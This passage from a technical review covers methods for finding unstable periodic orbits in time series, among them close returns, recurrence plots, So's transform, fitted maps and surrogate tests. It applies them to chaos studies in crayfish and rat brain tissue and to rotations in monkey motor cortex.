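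Pei and colleagues therefore counted a hit at period p only if p close returns occurred in a row. For independent values, this rule cuts the rate of accidental hits at period 3 to about one in two million. The search still found hits at periods 3 and 5, although the data contained no noise and the Hénon map has no orbits of either period. Pei and colleagues expect any approximate search to produce some false hits.

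Some of these hits come from the fixed point itself, because a state that repeats after one step also repeats after three. Given the multiplier above, a trajectory that starts within about 0.0003 of the fixed point will stay close long enough to pass the stricter period-3 test. A careful search has to remove such sub-periods before it reports an orbit. It also has to try several values of ε, because near misses count as returns if ε is too large, and the record may contain no returns at all if it is too small.

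Noise limits how small ε can be, which makes long orbits harder to find because they need a small ε. Pei and colleagues added random kicks to the map at every step and found that the exponential decline persisted as long as the kicks were smaller than ε. When the kicks were as large as ε, Θ rose from about 0.32 to 0.44, so long orbits disappeared from the counts sooner.

Other methods work better on short, noisy records because they look for a more specific pattern, such as an approach to an orbit followed by a departure. According to Pei and colleagues, these methods stop working at about period 4. On 3,000 noise-free points of the Hénon map, one of them detected only periods 1 and 2. It gave a small value for period 3, although the map has no orbit of that period, and its value for period 4, which does exist, was no higher than for surrogate data.

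All of this assumes that the same map was at work throughout the recording.

When the equations are available, a close return can serve as a first guess instead of a final answer. ChaosBook's *Fixed points, and how to get them* (2012) describes how to pass close returns to Newton's method, which improves the guess repeatedly until the orbit closes. A false period-3 hit in the Hénon map would then either fail to converge or end up at a fixed point. The chapter describes this kind of blind search as seriously flawed, because it is not systematic and can easily miss very important orbits.

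### Recurrence plots and DET

A recurrence plot shows the close returns at all periods in one picture. It has time on both axes and a black dot at (i, j) if the states at times i and j are less than ε apart. The main diagonal is always black, since every state is at zero distance from itself. If a system repeats exactly every p steps, the plot also has unbroken lines parallel to the diagonal, offset from it by p steps, 2p steps and so on along the time axis.

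The trajectory soon leaves an unstable orbit, so these lines are short. A visit to the Hénon map's fixed point appears as a small black square on the main diagonal, and a visit to its period-2 orbit as a small checkerboard. If the trajectory later returns to the same orbit, the pattern also appears away from the diagonal, where one axis covers the first visit and the other covers the second.

Bradley and Mantilla (2002), in *Recurrence plots and unstable periodic orbits*, used this to read the recurrence plot of a chaotic trajectory in the Lorenz system. They made separate plots for three of the system's unstable orbits, which go round one, two and five times before closing, and looked for the same patterns in the plot of the whole trajectory. The pattern of the two-turn orbit appeared at least four times along the diagonal. They suggest that one can also start by finding repeated blocks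 in the plot, then read off the states at those times.

The demonstration is convincing, but a pattern is easier to recognise when the orbit that makes it is already known. The reverse procedure relies on visual judgement, and Bradley and Mantilla do not report how often an observer would see similar blocks in a series without orbits. They do note that a large ε turns fine patterns into blobs, and that an unsuitable measure of distance can hide motion in a direction in which the attractor is thin. They also note that very unstable orbits may leave no mark and that long ones give small disturbances more time to grow. In their example, the one-turn orbit appeared often and the five-turn orbit rarely.

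The usual way to put a number on such a picture is the determinism measure, or DET. It is the share of black dots that belong to diagonal lines of at least some minimum length, leaving out the main diagonal:

DET = Σ l·P(l) / (number of black dots),

where P(l) is the number of diagonal lines of length l and the sum covers all lengths from the minimum upwards. If a plot has 1,000 such dots and 600 of them lie on lines that are long enough, DET is 0.6. A diagonal line means that two stretches of the trajectory ran side by side for a while, which is what one would expect if similar states have similar futures.

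Random processes can also have a high DET. Marwan (2010), in *How to avoid potential pitfalls in recurrence plot based data analysis*, gives the example of a process in which each value is a weighted sum of the previous three plus fresh random noise. Its DET is 0.6, although no deterministic rule produces the series. DET can also fail to distinguish periodic motion from chaos. In the Rössler system, another chaotic set of three equations, Marwan varied one parameter from 35 to 45. The motion is periodic only in a narrow range around 37, but DET stayed at about 0.94 throughout. The trajectory is so smooth, and the samples so close together, that nearly all dots fall on diagonal lines even when the motion is chaotic. Marwan warns against using DET or line lengths to identify unstable periodic orbits. The same caution applies to the DET values reported for GPT-2.

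Embedding can create diagonal lines by itself. If each state is a list of six successive values, the next state repeats five of them. Two states that are close by chance will therefore probably have close successors, even in a series of independent random numbers. Marwan found a line of length 17 in such a series, which would be plausible for a deterministic system. Smoothing the data before embedding has a similar effect. Slowly changing data also produce many dots next to the main diagonal, because each state is close to the one just before it. An analyst has to exclude a band around the diagonal to avoid counting these dots as returns.

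The choice of ε is again a compromise. Marwan cites a criterion that ε should be more than five times the standard deviation of the measurement noise, and a common rule that it should not exceed a tenth of the width of the region that the trajectory occupies. Both can hold only if the standard deviation of the noise is less than 2% of that width.

### Moving the data towards the orbit

The close-returns method uses only points that are already very near an orbit. So et al. (1996) proposed a way to use points farther away as well. So et al. (1997) describe a transformation that concentrates the data on the periodic orbits, which then appear as peaks in a histogram.

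The idea is easiest to see for a fixed point x* in one dimension. Near x* the map is almost a straight line with some slope m, so if x is one value in the series and x′ is the next,

x′ − x* ≈ m(x − x*).

Solving for x* gives (x′ − mx)/(1 − m). The analyst doesn't know the map but can estimate m by fitting a line to nearby points, so every pair of successive values gives its own estimate of where the fixed point is. The full formula, as Francis, So and colleagues, in *Differentiability Implies Continuity in Neuronal Dynamics*, describe it, has one more ingredient:

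z = (x′ − s·x)/(1 − s), with s = m + κ(x′ − x).

The analyst repeats the calculation with many random values of κ. At a true fixed point, x′ equals x, so the extra term vanishes and κ has no effect. Elsewhere, κ changes the result, which spreads out the points unrelated to an orbit.

The logistic map x → 4x(1−x) from earlier, which has a fixed point at 0.75, shows the effect. The table gives z, calculated with the map's exact slopes, for one point near the fixed point and one far from it.

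| κ | z for x = 0.74 | z for x = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.7498 | −5.30 |
| 0 | 0.7501 | −0.11 |
| 5 | 0.7507 | 0.08 |

The first point starts 0.01 from the fixed point and lands within 0.001 of it for every κ, while the second lands somewhere different each time. In a histogram of all the transformed points, those like the first pile up at 0.75 and those like the second form a low background. The principle is the same for maps with more dimensions and for longer periods, with a matrix of derivatives in place of the slope.

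The method needs a map smooth enough to have a slope and enough neighbouring points to estimate that slope. If noise or too few neighbours make the estimates poor, the points no longer land in the same place and the peak flattens. Pei and colleagues include this transform among the methods that reach only about period 4. Histogram bins that are too narrow break up a real peak, and bins that are too wide can merge two neighbouring peaks.

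A peak can also appear without any orbit. If successive values are independent, the estimated slopes are close to zero, and a pair with x′ ≈ x stays near x. Such pairs are most common where the data are densest, so the histogram has a peak there.

To check this, Francis and colleagues suggest setting the slope m to zero, so that the transform responds only to values that already nearly repeat, and comparing the result with that of the full transform. If the estimated slopes carry information about the map, the peak should be higher when they are included. In recordings from slices of rat brain, it was typically about five times as high.

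The check shows that the slopes help, but the size of a peak still needs to be compared with peaks from surrogate data. So and colleagues assessed their own detections this way, but software does not always make the comparison automatically. *NoLiTiA* (Weber and Oehrn, 2021) provides the transform in a free toolbox intended for users with little programming experience, and the default number of surrogates for this function is zero. Someone who runs it with the default settings will get a histogram, quite possibly with peaks, but no indication of how high the peaks would be by chance.

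### Fitting a map and solving for its orbits

A more ambitious approach is to estimate the whole map from the data and then solve for its periodic orbits. *Practical implementation of nonlinear time series methods*, by the developers of the TISEAN software package, explains the package's routine for doing this.

To predict what follows a state s, the routine looks at all the recorded states and averages the values that came after them. Recorded states close to s count for more, with weights

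w = exp(−d²/2h²),

where d is the distance from s and h is the bandwidth, which the user chooses. This gives a smooth estimate f of the map. The routine then looks for p states s(1), …, s(p) that make

Σ |s(n+1) − f(s(n))|²

as small as possible, with s(p+1) equal to s(1) so that the loop closes. If the sum is zero, the states form an exact periodic orbit of f. The search starts from many different stretches of the recorded data, and the output is a list of orbits with their sub-periods and an estimate of the largest multiplier of each.

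On the Hénon map this works well. The developers took 1,000 values, added 10% random noise and searched for orbits that close after six steps. They found the fixed point, the period-2 orbit and two period-6 orbits, and correctly found no period-3 orbit. A search for close returns could hardly have produced these results with so few noisy points. Averaging over neighbours reduces the noise, and the fitted map can have orbits that the recorded trajectory never closely visited.

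This example is favourable, though, because the developers added the noise to the finished series. The noise therefore blurred the measurements without changing the trajectory, as the kicks in Pei's experiments did. The developers also knew that the state consists of two values, so they could choose the embedding dimension to match. In a system of unknown dimension, a wrong choice would mean fitting a map to states that do not determine the next state.

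The result also depends on the bandwidth h. A small h makes f follow the noise, and a large one averages away the bends that give the real map its orbits. Some searches end in false minima, where the sum is smaller than in its surroundings but not zero, and the user has to identify these by inspection. Even for real orbits, the multipliers are less trustworthy than the positions. The routine's manual page, *Unstable periodic orbits*, recommends using the multipliers for comparisons, such as tests against surrogate data, but advises extra care if their actual values matter.

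The developers warn that, depending on h, the routine may always find good solutions, even if the data do not come from a deterministic system. They conclude that finding unstable periodic orbits is not a strong indicator of determinism. The manual adds that the term "unstable periodic orbits" is used "in a rather loose sense" in the routine.

The fitted map f has a fixed point, an orbit of period 1, whatever the data are, including coin tosses and share prices. Every prediction of f is a weighted average of recorded values, so it lies between the smallest and the largest of them. If the state is the smallest value repeated, the prediction cannot be lower than that value, and if it is the largest value repeated, the prediction cannot be higher. Since f is smooth, there must be a value in this range that f predicts will follow itself. Because a fixed point also repeats after two, three or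 six steps, a search for any period has at least one exact solution. This solution need not be unstable, but with a small bandwidth f can be steep enough to make it so.

An orbit of f belongs to the fitted map, and it is evidence about the system only if the fit is good. One can check the fit by testing the map's predictions on data not used in the fitting, as the TISEAN developers recommend for models in general, or by using the positions or multipliers of the orbits as the statistic in a surrogate test. If a neural network's update rule is known exactly, as in Jones's feedback loop, one can look for periodic orbits of the real map without fitting one.

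## Crayfish and brain tissue: orbit claims tested against surrogate data

Nobody has the exact equations of a living neuron, so researchers who looked for periodic orbits in nervous tissue in the 1990s had no list of known orbits to check their results against, like the one for the Hénon map. They came to rely on surrogate data instead. They reported orbits in crayfish and in slices of rat brain, and some hoped the same methods would eventually help control epileptic seizures.

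The first evidence from rat brain is weak because a simulated neuron without unstable orbits could produce much the same results. Later studies compared their findings with surrogate data, but most surrogates can rule out only fairly simple kinds of noise. The published tests leave it unclear whether the tissue has unstable periodic orbits.

### Counting encounters in the crayfish

The crayfish's caudal photoreceptor is a nerve cell in the tail that fires repeatedly, like a pacemaker. It is connected to a small network that processes signals from tailfan hairs that respond to moving water. *Characterization of Low-Dimensional Dynamics in the Crayfish Caudal Photoreceptor* (Pei and Moss, 1996) reports a search for unstable orbits in the cell's activity under stimuli like those in the animal's natural habitat.

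They used a method that Pierson and Moss had published a year earlier. At a period-1 orbit, successive intervals between spikes are equal. If the cell passes near an unstable period-1 orbit, successive intervals should become more alike and then less alike. For example, the intervals 130, 110, 102, 101, 97 and 108 milliseconds differ by 20, 8, 1, 4 and 11. This counts as one encounter because the differences shrink and then grow. To find orbits of period p, one compares each interval with the one p steps later.

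An encounter usually has five such points. Pei and colleagues explain that the method copes with short, noisy records because it doesn't use a small distance ε that noise could exceed. It can also distinguish an unstable orbit from a stable one because it requires a departure. It stops working at about period 4, where the pattern must last about twenty intervals and real encounters become no more common than accidental ones.

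Encounters often occur by chance at short periods. Five independent distances can come in 120 equally likely orders, and in 6 of these, or 5%, they shrink to a minimum in the middle and then grow. This would give about fifty chance encounters in a record of 1,000 intervals. The actual rate would differ somewhat, because neighbouring distances share an interval and a search may impose further conditions. A raw count therefore means little without the corresponding count for surrogates.

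Pei and Moss concluded that the cell has low-dimensional dynamics, meaning that a rule with only a few variables describes its behaviour, and that their findings "strongly suggest" chaos. Two years later, Pei and colleagues published results from 44 recordings of 19 animals. They subtracted the number of encounters in surrogates from the number in each recording. The difference fell by about 40% with each step added to the period, in line with the exponential decline they had derived for chaotic systems.

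However, they picked these 44 recordings from more than 1,000 because they showed strong signs of a period-2 orbit. The top 4% of 1,000 recordings of pure noise would also have high period-2 counts. Pei and colleagues were open about this selection, and it was reasonable for studying how encounters decline with the period, but it makes the 44 recordings weak evidence that the orbits exist. The number of all recordings that beat their surrogates would be more informative, since about 5% should do so by chance at the usual threshold. Pei and colleagues also called it "problematic" whether they had connected the three or four orbits they could see with the infinite set that chaos requires.

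### Chaos control without chaos

In 1994, Schiff and colleagues studied slices of rat hippocampus, a brain region often involved in epilepsy. A potassium-rich fluid made the neurons fire together in bursts, and the researchers plotted each interval between bursts against the previous one. They considered the network chaotic if the points repeatedly approached a fixed point from one direction and then left it along a straight line, alternating between sides of the fixed point and landing farther away each time. Trajectories near the Hénon map's fixed point behave the same way.

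They then tried to control the bursts. They estimated the fixed point and its direction of approach from the plot, and timed electrical pulses to place the next state on the line of approach, from which the network would in theory move towards the fixed point by itself. The intervals became much more regular, and a reversed procedure called anticontrol, which pushes the state away from the fixed point, made them less regular. These results seemed to be good evidence for the orbit, because the method is supposed to depend on it.

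Christini and Collins (1995), in *Controlling Neuronal Noise Using Chaos Control*, got similar results from a simulated neuron that had no such orbit. They used the FitzHugh–Nagumo model, a standard pair of equations for a cell's voltage and its recovery after a spike. Without noise the model fired every 0.761 seconds, and a little noise made the intervals vary around that value. Analysis of the equations showed no unstable fixed point of the kind in question. Yet a run of 791 spikes contained several sequences that met the 1994 criteria, approaching an apparent fixed point and leaving it in growing jumps along a line.

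Control also worked on the model. Christini and Collins found that the pulses mostly removed intervals longer than the chosen fixed point, because a pulse can make the cell fire early and so shorten a long interval. When the estimated fixed point was higher, there were fewer long intervals to remove and control was less effective, as in the rat slices. Christini and Collins even got similar results by applying the procedure to independent random numbers with a mean of 0.761 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.02 seconds.

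In a surrogate test, Christini and Collins generated ten series of 5,000 intervals from the model and compared each with ten random shuffles. The test correctly showed no significant excess of apparent fixed points in the original series, with p-values between 0.37 and 0.90.

The simulation shows that the 1994 evidence could have come from noise, though it does not prove that the slices lacked unstable orbits. Schiff's own group had also found, in a separate study, that most series from similar slices showed no evidence of deterministic structure, which supports Christini and Collins.

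The group's later work used better statistics, including the surrogate tests that So and colleagues used to check their transform's peaks in brain-slice data. *Periodic orbits* (1998), by So, Schiff and three colleagues, reports unstable orbits in data from three levels of organisation in the mammalian brain and describes the identification as rigorous. But the searches also found no orbits for long periods, which Francis and colleagues call "dynamically dark" and consider troublesome. The orbits may disappear as the tissue changes. If only about one stretch in twenty tested positive at the 5% level, though, chance could explain the positive results, so the statistics have to include the dark periods too.

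### What the common surrogates preserve

Random shuffling was a fair test of Christini and Collins's model because the model's intervals were nearly independent. It is too easy a test for most recordings, and *Surrogate time series* describes several stricter ones.

Randomly shuffling the data tests the null hypothesis that the values are independent draws from a fixed distribution. This hypothesis is as easy to reject for most continuous processes as it was for the daily temperatures. Fernando and Guitchounts's permuted layers were a control of this general type.

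Phase randomisation also preserves how values depend on earlier ones, as far as correlations can describe it. A Fourier transform expresses the series as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude and a phase (its starting position). The method keeps the amplitudes, replaces the phases with random ones and adds the waves up again. The new series has the same mean, variance and autocorrelation (the correlation between the series and a delayed copy of itself). The null hypothesis is that the data come from a linear process with Gaussian noise, in which each value is a weighted sum of earlier values and random inputs. Such a process can oscillate and look quite regular for a while.

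The values of a phase-randomised series follow a bell curve, whereas intervals between spikes are always positive and often have a skewed distribution. A test could reject the null hypothesis for this reason alone. Amplitude-adjusted surrogates avoid the problem in three steps:

1. Replace the recorded values with Gaussian random numbers in the same rank order, so that the largest number stands where the largest value stood, and so on.
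2. Randomise the phases of this Gaussian series.
3. Put the original values back, in the rank order of the randomised series.

The null hypothesis now allows for a linear Gaussian process measured through a fixed, reversible distortion. In short or strongly correlated series, however, the method weakens the main rhythm and adds power at other frequencies. *Surrogate time series* shows this in 4,096 measurements of the breathing rate of a patient with sleep apnoea. The surrogates were visibly less rhythmic than the patient's breathing, so a test might have mistaken an ordinary rhythm for nonlinear dynamics.

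Iterated surrogates correct most of this error. The procedure alternates between restoring the original wave amplitudes, which slightly changes the values, and restoring the original values by rank, which slightly changes the amplitudes. It stops when another round makes no difference.

All surrogate methods that use a Fourier transform treat the series as a loop in which the last value leads back to the first. If those two values are far apart, the jump between them adds spurious roughness throughout the surrogates. The usual remedy is to use a stretch of data whose ends match. In one example in *Surrogate time series*, cutting 1,500 values to 1,350 was enough. For irregular data with a long-term trend, *Small-shuffle surrogate data* (Nakamura and Small, 2005) proposes shuffling values only over short distances, which preserves the trend but destroys any short-term dynamics.

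Even with good surrogates, a test can reject the null hypothesis for reasons unrelated to a nonlinear rule. *Surrogate time series* applies an exponential function to a linear random series, then computes differences between values five steps apart. The exponential makes the peaks more pronounced than the troughs, and the differences turn this into slow rises and fast falls. A test rejects the null hypothesis at the 99% level, although the underlying process is linear. Giving an ordinary linear series a single large kick also leads to a rejection.

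### Correlated noise in orbit searches

In 1999, Dolan and colleagues examined surrogates specifically for orbit searches. They argued that random shuffling combined with a simple search for recurrences tests the appropriate null hypothesis, according to *Surrogate Test to Distinguish between Chaotic and Pseudoperiodic Time Series* by Luo, Nakamura and Small. Luo and colleagues, citing a 1997 paper by Petracchi, warn that correlations between successive cycles can make the result look much more significant than it is.

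A simple calculation, not from either study, shows how serious this can be. Suppose that each interval's deviation from the average is minus half the previous deviation plus Gaussian noise. Short intervals then tend to follow long ones. Without noise, the deviations would halve in size at every step, so the fixed point is stable and there is no unstable orbit.

A trajectory leaving the Hénon map's fixed point zigzags, so a naive search might count zigzags, meaning intervals that are longer than both neighbours or shorter than both. In a shuffled series, two thirds of the intervals meet this condition. In the correlated series, the differences between successive intervals have a correlation of −0.75 with the differences that follow them, and the share of zigzags is

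1/2 + arcsin(0.75)/π ≈ 0.77.

A record of 1,000 intervals would contain about 770 zigzags, and its shuffles would contain about 665. The number in the shuffles typically varies by only about 13, so the record would almost certainly contain more zigzags than any of 1,000 shuffles, giving p = 1/1001 even though there is no unstable orbit. Phase-randomised surrogates would keep the correlation and also contain about 770 zigzags. The method of Pierson and Moss also requires the differences to shrink and grow, so the size of its bias would differ, but it too needs surrogates that preserve correlations.

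Dolan and colleagues also proposed a surrogate that preserves more of the data. As *Surrogate time series* describes it, the method divides the range of values into bins and records how often each bin follows another. It then generates a new series by moving randomly between bins with the same frequencies. The new series is a Markov chain, a random process in which the next step depends only on the present state. This surrogate would reproduce the zigzags in the example above.

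*Surrogate time series* casts doubt on this test because a Markov chain with narrow enough bins and a long enough memory can imitate almost any deterministic system, including its periodic orbits. In the logistic map, the next value depends only on the present one. A chain with very narrow bins would follow the map closely and visit the same orbits about as often, so the test would find nothing even though the orbits exist. In the Hénon map, the next value depends on the last two, so the test might reject a chain with a memory of one value, but a chain with a memory of two would be hard to distinguish from the map. A rejection may therefore show only that the chain had too little memory or too few bins.

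### Series that visibly cycle

Heartbeats and some seizure recordings are so obviously rhythmic that linear noise is not a plausible explanation. In a 1995 paper on an epileptic recording, Theiler proposed making surrogates by cutting the series into cycles and shuffling them. This preserves what happens within each cycle but destroys any dependence between cycles. However, the shuffled cycles often don't join smoothly, and cutting in the right places requires knowing the period precisely.

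Small, Yu and Harrison (2001), in *Surrogate Test for Pseudoperiodic Time Series Data*, avoid the cuts. They reconstruct the system's states by delay embedding and start the surrogate at a randomly chosen recorded state. At each step, they pick another recorded state at random, strongly favouring those near the current one, and move to the state that followed it in the recording. Repeating this produces a path that goes round the same cycle as the data but keeps switching between passages of the recording. Since switches that are too large make the surrogate no better than a shuffle and ones that are too small make it a copy of the data, they choose the setting that gives the most short segments in common with the original.

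Small and colleagues tested the null hypothesis that the data came from a periodic orbit with uncorrelated noise. They compared the correlation dimension of the data with that of 30 surrogates. The correlation dimension estimates how many dimensions the points fill at small scales. In simulations of the Rössler system with noise, the test correctly distinguished chaos from a stable orbit of period 6. But it also rejected the null hypothesis for a periodic signal with correlated noise, even though such a signal is neither chaotic nor unstable.

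Luo and colleagues designed their surrogates to allow for correlated noise. They add a delayed copy of the series to the series itself,

y(i) = αx(i) + βx(i+τ), with α² + β² = 1,

and vary α at random to produce many surrogates. If x repeats every hundred steps, so does y, whatever the weights are. If x is chaotic, the sum will usually have a more complicated structure. The delay τ has to be long enough for the noise to become uncorrelated, and the signal and its delayed copy should be uncorrelated too, so that the surrogates have about the same noise level as the data. With 5% correlated measurement noise the method gave the right answer in four simulated cases, two periodic and two chaotic. At 10% it no longer detected the chaos.

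The two methods gave different but compatible results for healthy human heartbeats. Small and colleagues rejected the hypothesis of a periodic orbit with uncorrelated noise, and remarked that the simplest explanation was a periodic system with correlated noise. Luo and colleagues could not reject their null hypothesis, which includes many kinds of correlated noise. The recordings also differed in length. Small and colleagues had 10,000 measurements at 50 per second, or 200 seconds, while Luo and colleagues had 8,975 at 1,000 per second, or about nine seconds. That is only about ten beats in a resting person, too few to show much about how one beat depends on the last.

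The table gives some explanations that remain possible after a test has rejected each null hypothesis. None of them requires an unstable periodic orbit.

| Surrogate | Null hypothesis | Still possible after a rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | Independent draws from one distribution | Any correlated noise |
| Phase randomisation | Linear process with Gaussian noise | The same process measured on a distorted scale |
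| Amplitude-adjusted or iterated | The same, with a fixed and reversible distortion | Irreversible distortion, a process that changes over time, nonlinear noise |
| Markov chain of Dolan and colleagues | The next value depends only on the present bin | Noise with a longer memory |
| Small and colleagues | Periodic orbit with uncorrelated noise | Periodic orbit with correlated noise |
| Luo and colleagues | Periodic signal with noise uncorrelated over long delays | Periodic orbit that noise repeatedly disturbs |

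### A human seizure

*Surrogate time series* applies the iterated method to a recording of 1,875 values made inside a patient's skull during an epileptic seizure. The test measured predictability by finding similar moments, earlier and later in the recording, and averaging what followed them. The prediction error was smaller for the seizure than for all 99 surrogates, which was just enough to reject linear noise at the 99% level.

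The predictions were still poor. The typical error was more than half the signal's typical size, which makes low-dimensional chaos unlikely. Other researchers had reported chaos in similar seizure activity, but their reports were criticised. *Surrogate time series* mentions another candidate from the literature, a limit cycle with noise, in which case the seizure would involve a stable periodic orbit. The test could not distinguish chaos from a noisy limit cycle, because both are nonlinear.

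### Forcing the tissue onto a fixed point

Researchers can intervene in living tissue as well as analyse recordings from it. In *Identification of determinism in noisy neuronal systems*, Slutzky, Cvitanovic and Mogul (2002) tested candidate fixed points in rat hippocampus by forcing the tissue's activity onto them.

The first test was passive and used 12 recordings of bursts. In a deterministic system with little noise, states that start close together should still be fairly close one step later. In the rat data, they spread over more than half the available range in a single step. The results looked much like those for shuffled data and gave no evidence of determinism. Each recording had only five surrogates, so the p-value could not have been below 1/6 whatever the result.

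The active test gave a more positive result. Slutzky and colleagues used electrical pulses to hold the interval between bursts at a candidate fixed point, then measured how far the next, unstimulated interval moved away. They repeated this at an arbitrary point nearby for comparison. Across 102 candidates, the interval typically moved 0.258 seconds from the candidate fixed point and 0.404 seconds from the arbitrary one (p < 0.004). The difference was significant for the 51 candidates found by a method that tracks a fixed point as it drifts, but not for the 51 found by So's transform alone (p = 0.07).

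Slutzky and colleagues took this as support for some local determinism. They had particular reason to want such a check because Schreiber, who co-wrote *Surrogate time series*, had raised the possibility of false detections.

But independent intervals could also pass this test. If the next interval does not depend on the forced one, it will usually be close to the overall average. The system will then seem to stay near a candidate close to the average but not near one far from it. As with the transform, false candidates are most likely where the data are densest, which is often near the average.

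The details fit this explanation quite well. When the arbitrary point lay below the fixed point, the movement rose by 0.23 seconds, from 0.18 to 0.41. The shifts were between 0.1 and 0.4 seconds, so we would expect roughly this increase if the next interval did not depend on the forced one. When the arbitrary point lay above the fixed point, there was no significant difference (p = 0.8). That would make sense if the average interval was a little longer than the estimated fixed point, though Slutzky and colleagues also had less data on this side because the tissue often fired before the intended moment.

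A better test would be to force several different intervals and plot the next interval against each. If the intervals were independent, the plot would be a flat line. Near an unstable fixed point like the Hénon map's, a forced interval slightly below the fixed point should be followed by one that is further above it. When Slutzky and colleagues forced the Hénon map to 0.43, which is 0.2 below its fixed point, the next value was about 0.9, almost 0.3 above it.

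## Motor cortex: rotations that smooth data can produce

Fernando and Guitchounts borrowed the idea of looking for rotations from neuroscience. In *Neural population dynamics during reaching* (2012), Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues reported that activity in the motor cortex, a part of the brain that controls movement, rotates when a monkey reaches for a target. As with the Llama result, the question is whether ordinary data could produce the same picture, although Churchland and colleagues did not claim to have found a periodic orbit.

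Smooth data can easily produce curves and loops in a low-dimensional plot. The rotations in motor cortex have passed a fairly strict test against this explanation, but researchers still disagree about what causes them.

### Fitting a rotation to a reach

Churchland and colleagues recorded from four monkeys as they reached for targets on a screen, in some experiments reaching around barriers. They recorded 469 single neurons with individual electrodes, and another 364 neurons or small groups of neurons with implanted arrays. This gave nine data sets, each with 27 to 108 kinds of reach, called conditions. For every neuron and condition, they averaged the firing rate over many repetitions.

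They then subtracted the average over all conditions from each neuron's activity, so that only the differences between reaches remained. Principal component analysis (PCA) reduced these differences to six numbers at each moment. Finally, they took 200 milliseconds around the start of the movement, sampled every 10 milliseconds, and fitted the equation

x′ = Mx.

Here x is the state (the six numbers), x′ is its rate of change and M is a matrix that stays the same for all moments and conditions. Their method, jPCA, requires M to be skew-symmetric, meaning that each entry is minus its mirror image across the diagonal. In two dimensions the equation then becomes

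x₁′ = −ωx₂, x₂′ = ωx₁.

The state always moves at right angles to its position vector, so it circles the origin at a fixed distance and at ω radians per second. In six dimensions there are up to three planes with such a rotation, and jPCA plots the one with the fastest rotation.

Because of this restriction, jPCA can only return rotations. If the states moved straight outwards, the best ω would be zero, but noisy data nearly always give some rotation. jPCA also orients the plot so that the average rotation is anticlockwise. The evidence therefore has to come from how well the matrix fits. Churchland and colleagues compared its R², the share of the variation in x′ that the fit explains, with that of an unrestricted matrix. For motor cortex, the skew-symmetric matrix did nearly as well with only 15 free numbers instead of 36. However, two poor fits can also have similar R² values. Values of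 0.19 and 0.20, for example, would leave most of the variation unexplained.

The plane with the strongest rotation captured 28% of the variance on average, a substantial share of the data. Churchland and colleagues ran the same analysis on recordings from the monkeys' muscles and on two kinds of simulated neurons, one that followed the hand's velocity and another that followed a mixture of position, velocity, acceleration and jerk. None of these showed strong, consistent rotations. The muscles are a good comparison because their activity also rises and falls several times during a reach.

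The circles in the fitted equation are periodic orbits, but they cannot be unstable because small deviations neither grow nor shrink (every multiplier has an absolute value of exactly 1). The data used for the fit also cover less than a full circle. In two of the monkeys, the fitted speeds for fast and slow reaches were between 8.8 and 13.5 radians per second, or 0.28 to 0.43 of a turn in 200 milliseconds. Over a longer stretch, the rotation lasts for one to one and a half cycles. The analysis shows that different reaches rotate in the same direction in the same plane, but it does not show that the state returns to an earlier value.

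### Rotations from time lags

In *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*, Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019) reanalysed one of the data sets, which had 218 neurons and 108 conditions. They sorted the neurons by when their average activity peaked and found a wave of activity that passed through the population in roughly the same order for every reach. A consistent order is enough to make the population's activity rotate. If one neuron's activity follows a sine wave and another's a cosine wave, plotting one against the other gives a circle.

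To test how little is needed to produce a rotation, they simulated 218 neurons that each produced a single bump of activity. The bump's height was random in every condition, and each neuron peaked slightly later than the one before it. The neurons had no rhythm, did not respond to reach direction and did not influence one another.

At first, jPCA returned only noise. Lebedev and colleagues then delayed the sequence in half of the conditions, so that the first neuron peaked at 200 milliseconds instead of 50, and jPCA produced circles. It produced no circles when all the neurons peaked together, even though the starting times still differed between conditions.

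Lebedev and colleagues trace the initial failure to subtracting the average over conditions, which removes any sequence that all conditions share. In the simulation, this left only random variation in the heights of the bumps, which was unrelated between neurons and so had no common rotation. jPCA produced circles when half of the conditions were delayed, because the sequence then differed between conditions. It also produced them when the subtraction was left out. Lebedev and colleagues call the subtraction arbitrary, but it usefully guards against a sequence that is the same for every reach, though it fails if the timing varies. Churchland and colleagues aligned their recordings to the start of the movement, which should remove most such delays, but perhaps not all.

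Another demonstration by Lebedev and colleagues is less convincing. They used linear regression to turn the neurons' activity into a circle and then into a figure eight, and both fits also worked on conditions they had left out. But the regression was fitted to the desired shape and could give each of 218 neurons its own weight, which is far more freedom than jPCA has. The result shows that the neurons' activity reliably indicates how much time has passed, which is enough information to produce almost any curve.

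*Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) cites Lebedev and colleagues as showing that jPCA finds rotational dynamics even when they do not exist. This is slightly too strong, since the simulated activity does rotate. But the simulation has no rule by which the neurons' present state produces the next one.

### Waves from principal component analysis

PCA can introduce apparent oscillations before jPCA is applied. *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023), the paper Dyer and Kording were commenting on, shows that smooth signals, or copies of one signal shifted in time, have wave-like principal components even if none of the signals oscillates.

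It is fairly easy to see why shifts have this effect. Suppose that a neuron's activity f(t) rises and falls once, but a little earlier or later on each occasion. For a small delay δ,

f(t − δ) ≈ f(t) − δf′(t) + ½δ²f″(t).

PCA subtracts the average, which is close to f. The largest remaining differences have the shape of f′, which goes up and then down, and the next largest have roughly the shape of f″, which goes up, down and up again. Plotted side by side, these shapes look like waves of increasing frequency, although every recording contains only one bump.

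In a blog post, Konstantin (2012) generated 50 random levels, held each for five steps and made 1,000 copies of the result, each shifted by a random amount. The principal components of the copies were sine and cosine waves. Because all shifts were equally likely, the correlation between two positions depended only on the distance between them, and the principal components of such data are always waves.

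The same thing happens with a random walk. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, considered walks with many more dimensions than steps. In so many dimensions, independent steps are nearly perpendicular to one another, which makes it possible to calculate the components. For a long walk of n steps, the position along component k at time t is proportional to

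cos(πkt/n),

and the component's share of the variance is 6/(π²k²).

The first component therefore has about 61% of the variance and the second about 15%, so a two-dimensional plot captures about three quarters of the variance of a random walk with no preferred direction. The high share of variance here is not a sign of simple underlying dynamics. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein confirmed the formulas with a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions.

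The first component is half a wave and the second is a full one, so plotting them against each other gives a parabola. Plotting the third against the second gives a curve that crosses itself, which looks like a return to an earlier state even though the walk never returns to one in the full space. By the formula, the walk reaches the crossing one sixth and five sixths of the way through. After m perpendicular steps of equal length, a walk is √m step lengths from where it started, so in a walk of 64 steps these two states are about 6.5 step lengths apart.

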